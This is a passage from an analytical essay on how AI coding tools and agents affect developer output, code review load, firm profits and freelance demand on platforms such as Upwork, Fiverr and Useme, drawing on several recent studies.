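| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Not all of this increase came from AI, since developers who hadn't adopted the tools faced the same target and other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 usage levels, raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.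 Starting to use AI added only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Developers chose how much to use AI, and productive ones may have used it more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also regard the company as close to a best case, so their results are better read as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

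There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gives people a reason to do so. Pull requests got larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These results do not show whether the added code was valuable, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. The difference could still help explain why METR found a slowdown on mature projects while work on isolated tasks got faster. Managers gained the most, 86%, probably because they had written little code before. Like the salesperson with customer data, they could do work that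 would otherwise have gone to someone else.

By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but output had only doubled. It could have risen tenfold if AI had done 90% of the work without needing anyone's time. People still had to decide what to build, direct the tools and get the result approved, and the label doesn't show how much of this they did.

### Who checks the code

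Approval became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Most of the extra pull requests went to automated review or were approved without comment. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

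AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers were slow to get to them or had more to discuss, not that the code needed more repair.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures would miss faults that surface a year later or code that has become harder to maintain. METR's studies of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code also give some reason to be cautious about approvals given without explanation.

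*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their creator. A tally of merged code counts these changes as finished work, whether they needed no comment or nobody else looked at them.

### From code to profit

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. The 30% may understate how much new software people wrote, because a release can contain more than it used to. But a release is closer than a code change to something a customer can use.

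Firms' own reported results show a similar gap. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In an Upwork press release (2026), the economist Nick Bloom describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which most firms reported little measurable impact from AI so far. Bloom advises Upwork, whose business depends on demand for human expertise, but the result agrees with McKinsey's.

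However, profit is a poor measure of whether AI can do the work. If every accounting firm prepares its files in half the time, competition may force them all to cut prices, so the benefit goes to their clients. Executives also may not know how much AI contributed to a year's results. These surveys are evidence that adopting agents hasn't yet transformed most firms' finances, but they are only weak evidence of what the agents did.

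### Work sold one task at a time

Of all the work in the economy, freelance jobs are the most similar to the tasks that benchmarks test. A client on Upwork can use AI instead of posting a job, without having to redesign a department or find other duties for an employee. If execution work consists of separate tasks that AI already completes, the effects of AI should appear earlier and more strongly in freelance markets than in ordinary employment.

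Demand for some freelance work fell soon after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings between July 2021 and July 2023, in which demand for easily automated work fell 21% relative to manual work. The effect on individual workers was smaller at first. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports on a study of 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork, who got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month in the first few months, with the most experienced writers losing the most.

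Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork workers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They chose Upwork partly because its short, task-based contracts directly measure demand for each worker and its clients choose among many people who could plausibly do the same job.

Siddiq and Zhang wanted to know whether clients still cared who did the work. They used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each worker would get in a quarter from the worker's profile text, education, past jobs, client ratings and posted hourly rate. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with different exposure to AI.

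In the categories most exposed to AI, information about a worker's skills, experience and reputation became about 7.8% less important than in a category with no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important. Workers with strong profiles also lost part of their advantage, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is turning some freelance work into a commodity, where clients increasingly see one worker as a substitute for another.

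The effects grew with time. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that in the most exposed categories, cheaper workers won about 3.2% more contracts than expected over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, but about 7.9% more from mid-2025 to early 2026. Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%.

These changes are modest for a market in which clients can stop hiring at any time. If AI could have done most of the exposed work unaided, demand for people should have fallen much further. The results fit better with people still delivering the work but using AI to do it, which makes an inexperienced writer's draft look more like an expert's.

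The data probably understate the losses, though. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so their sample leaves out anyone who had closed an account by then. It also includes only people who had started a contract in 2022, so it excludes newcomers. The contracts end before the release of the agent that completed 41% of the Remote Labor Index. The profiles and prices may also differ from what clients saw when they hired, except for reputation, which the researchers could reconstruct for each quarter.

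### Small jobs and large ones

The losses are greatest among low-priced contracts. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200, falls within that range. Huxiu also cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025, in which postings for writing fell 32% and those for translation fell 20%.

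In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell 29.3%, according to Huxiu, while the whole market fell 19.1%. Much of the decline therefore wasn't specific to simple work. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* mentions two other causes, a labour market that Upwork didn't expect to improve and changes to Google's search that were sending it fewer new clients. The search changes may themselves be a consequence of AI, but they affect who finds Upwork, not whether AI can do the work posted there.

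At Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, the number of buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by about 18%.

The median price of freelance jobs can rise even if freelancers don't charge more for the same job. If five jobs pay $50, $50, $100, $200 and $300, the median is $100. If clients give the two $50 jobs to AI, the median rises to $200, although the remaining jobs pay the same as before. This may be what happened in Poland. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on nearly 125,000 contracts that freelancers settled through the platform Useme. The number of copywriting contracts fell 12% in a year and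 the number of translation contracts fell 14%, but the median value of a copywriting contract rose by more than 22%. The head of Useme says that copywriters now do larger projects instead of small tasks, which would also raise the median.

AI can evidently also lead clients to buy more of some kinds of work by making them cheaper to produce. Useme's video contracts grew by more than two thirds, partly because AI makes editing faster. On Upwork, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%, so freelancers' total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. Upwork also reports that contracts in which specialists combine AI with an established field, such as consulting, grew 72% in number and 22% in earnings.

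In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance projects. OpenAI's summary describes new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related work. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same type in the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

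Freelance projects in which clients ask for AI pay more mostly because they involve more work. The results describe these projects, not jobs that AI does. They are also associations in different sets of contracts, and clients may attach the AI label to projects that would have been large anyway. But the study gives no sign that work on AI projects is shrinking into smaller tasks. If clients now handle the small pieces themselves, the freelance market may become less like a benchmark over time, because the remaining work comes in larger and more varied projects.

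### Where the gains go

Review is the best-documented reason why output grows much less than the speed of individual tasks. To see how large the effect of such a bottleneck can be, suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a software release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can make 1.3 times as many. These figures match the 180% and 30% increases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, although 180% is the top of their range and the 36% was chosen to make the numbers fit.

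If people need to review AI's work to find out whether it is right, the time they spend counts against the claim that AI already completes the work. But they may also review it out of habit, or because the company wants a person to answer for the result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review spread without a visible rise in reversed changes. If that holds for several years, part of the gap will close even without better agents.

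Coordination is harder to measure. A finished feature may have to wait for another team's feature or for a decision about the release date, and faster coding doesn't shorten either wait. Coordination might explain the small gains in older repositories, since changes to old code tend to affect more people, but the older technology could explain them equally well. Freelance work needs less coordination, so if coordination were the main obstacle, AI should have displaced freelancers faster than employees. Nobody has yet compared the two groups on the same tasks.

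Slow adoption explains some of the gap. At the company with the target, the announcement alone changed little. In one of the researchers' analyses, developers' output was 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and about twice its earlier level after nine months. Most firms have started later and with smaller budgets. If adoption is the main constraint, McKinsey's 37% should rise as the firms now scaling up agents gain experience. But slow adoption can't explain why developers who already produce much more code release only a little more software.

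Weak demand could explain why downloads didn't grow with releases. A company can publish twice as many apps, but its customers don't have twice as much time to use them. Similarly, the sales director may need only one memo each quarter, however easily the analyst could write another. Unlike review, this explanation doesn't suggest that AI is less capable, because a memo can be complete even if nobody needs it. Weak demand can also make AI look more capable than it is. When a firm cancels a translation because it has less money to spend, Upwork's figures don't distinguish that lost contract from one lost to ChatGPT.
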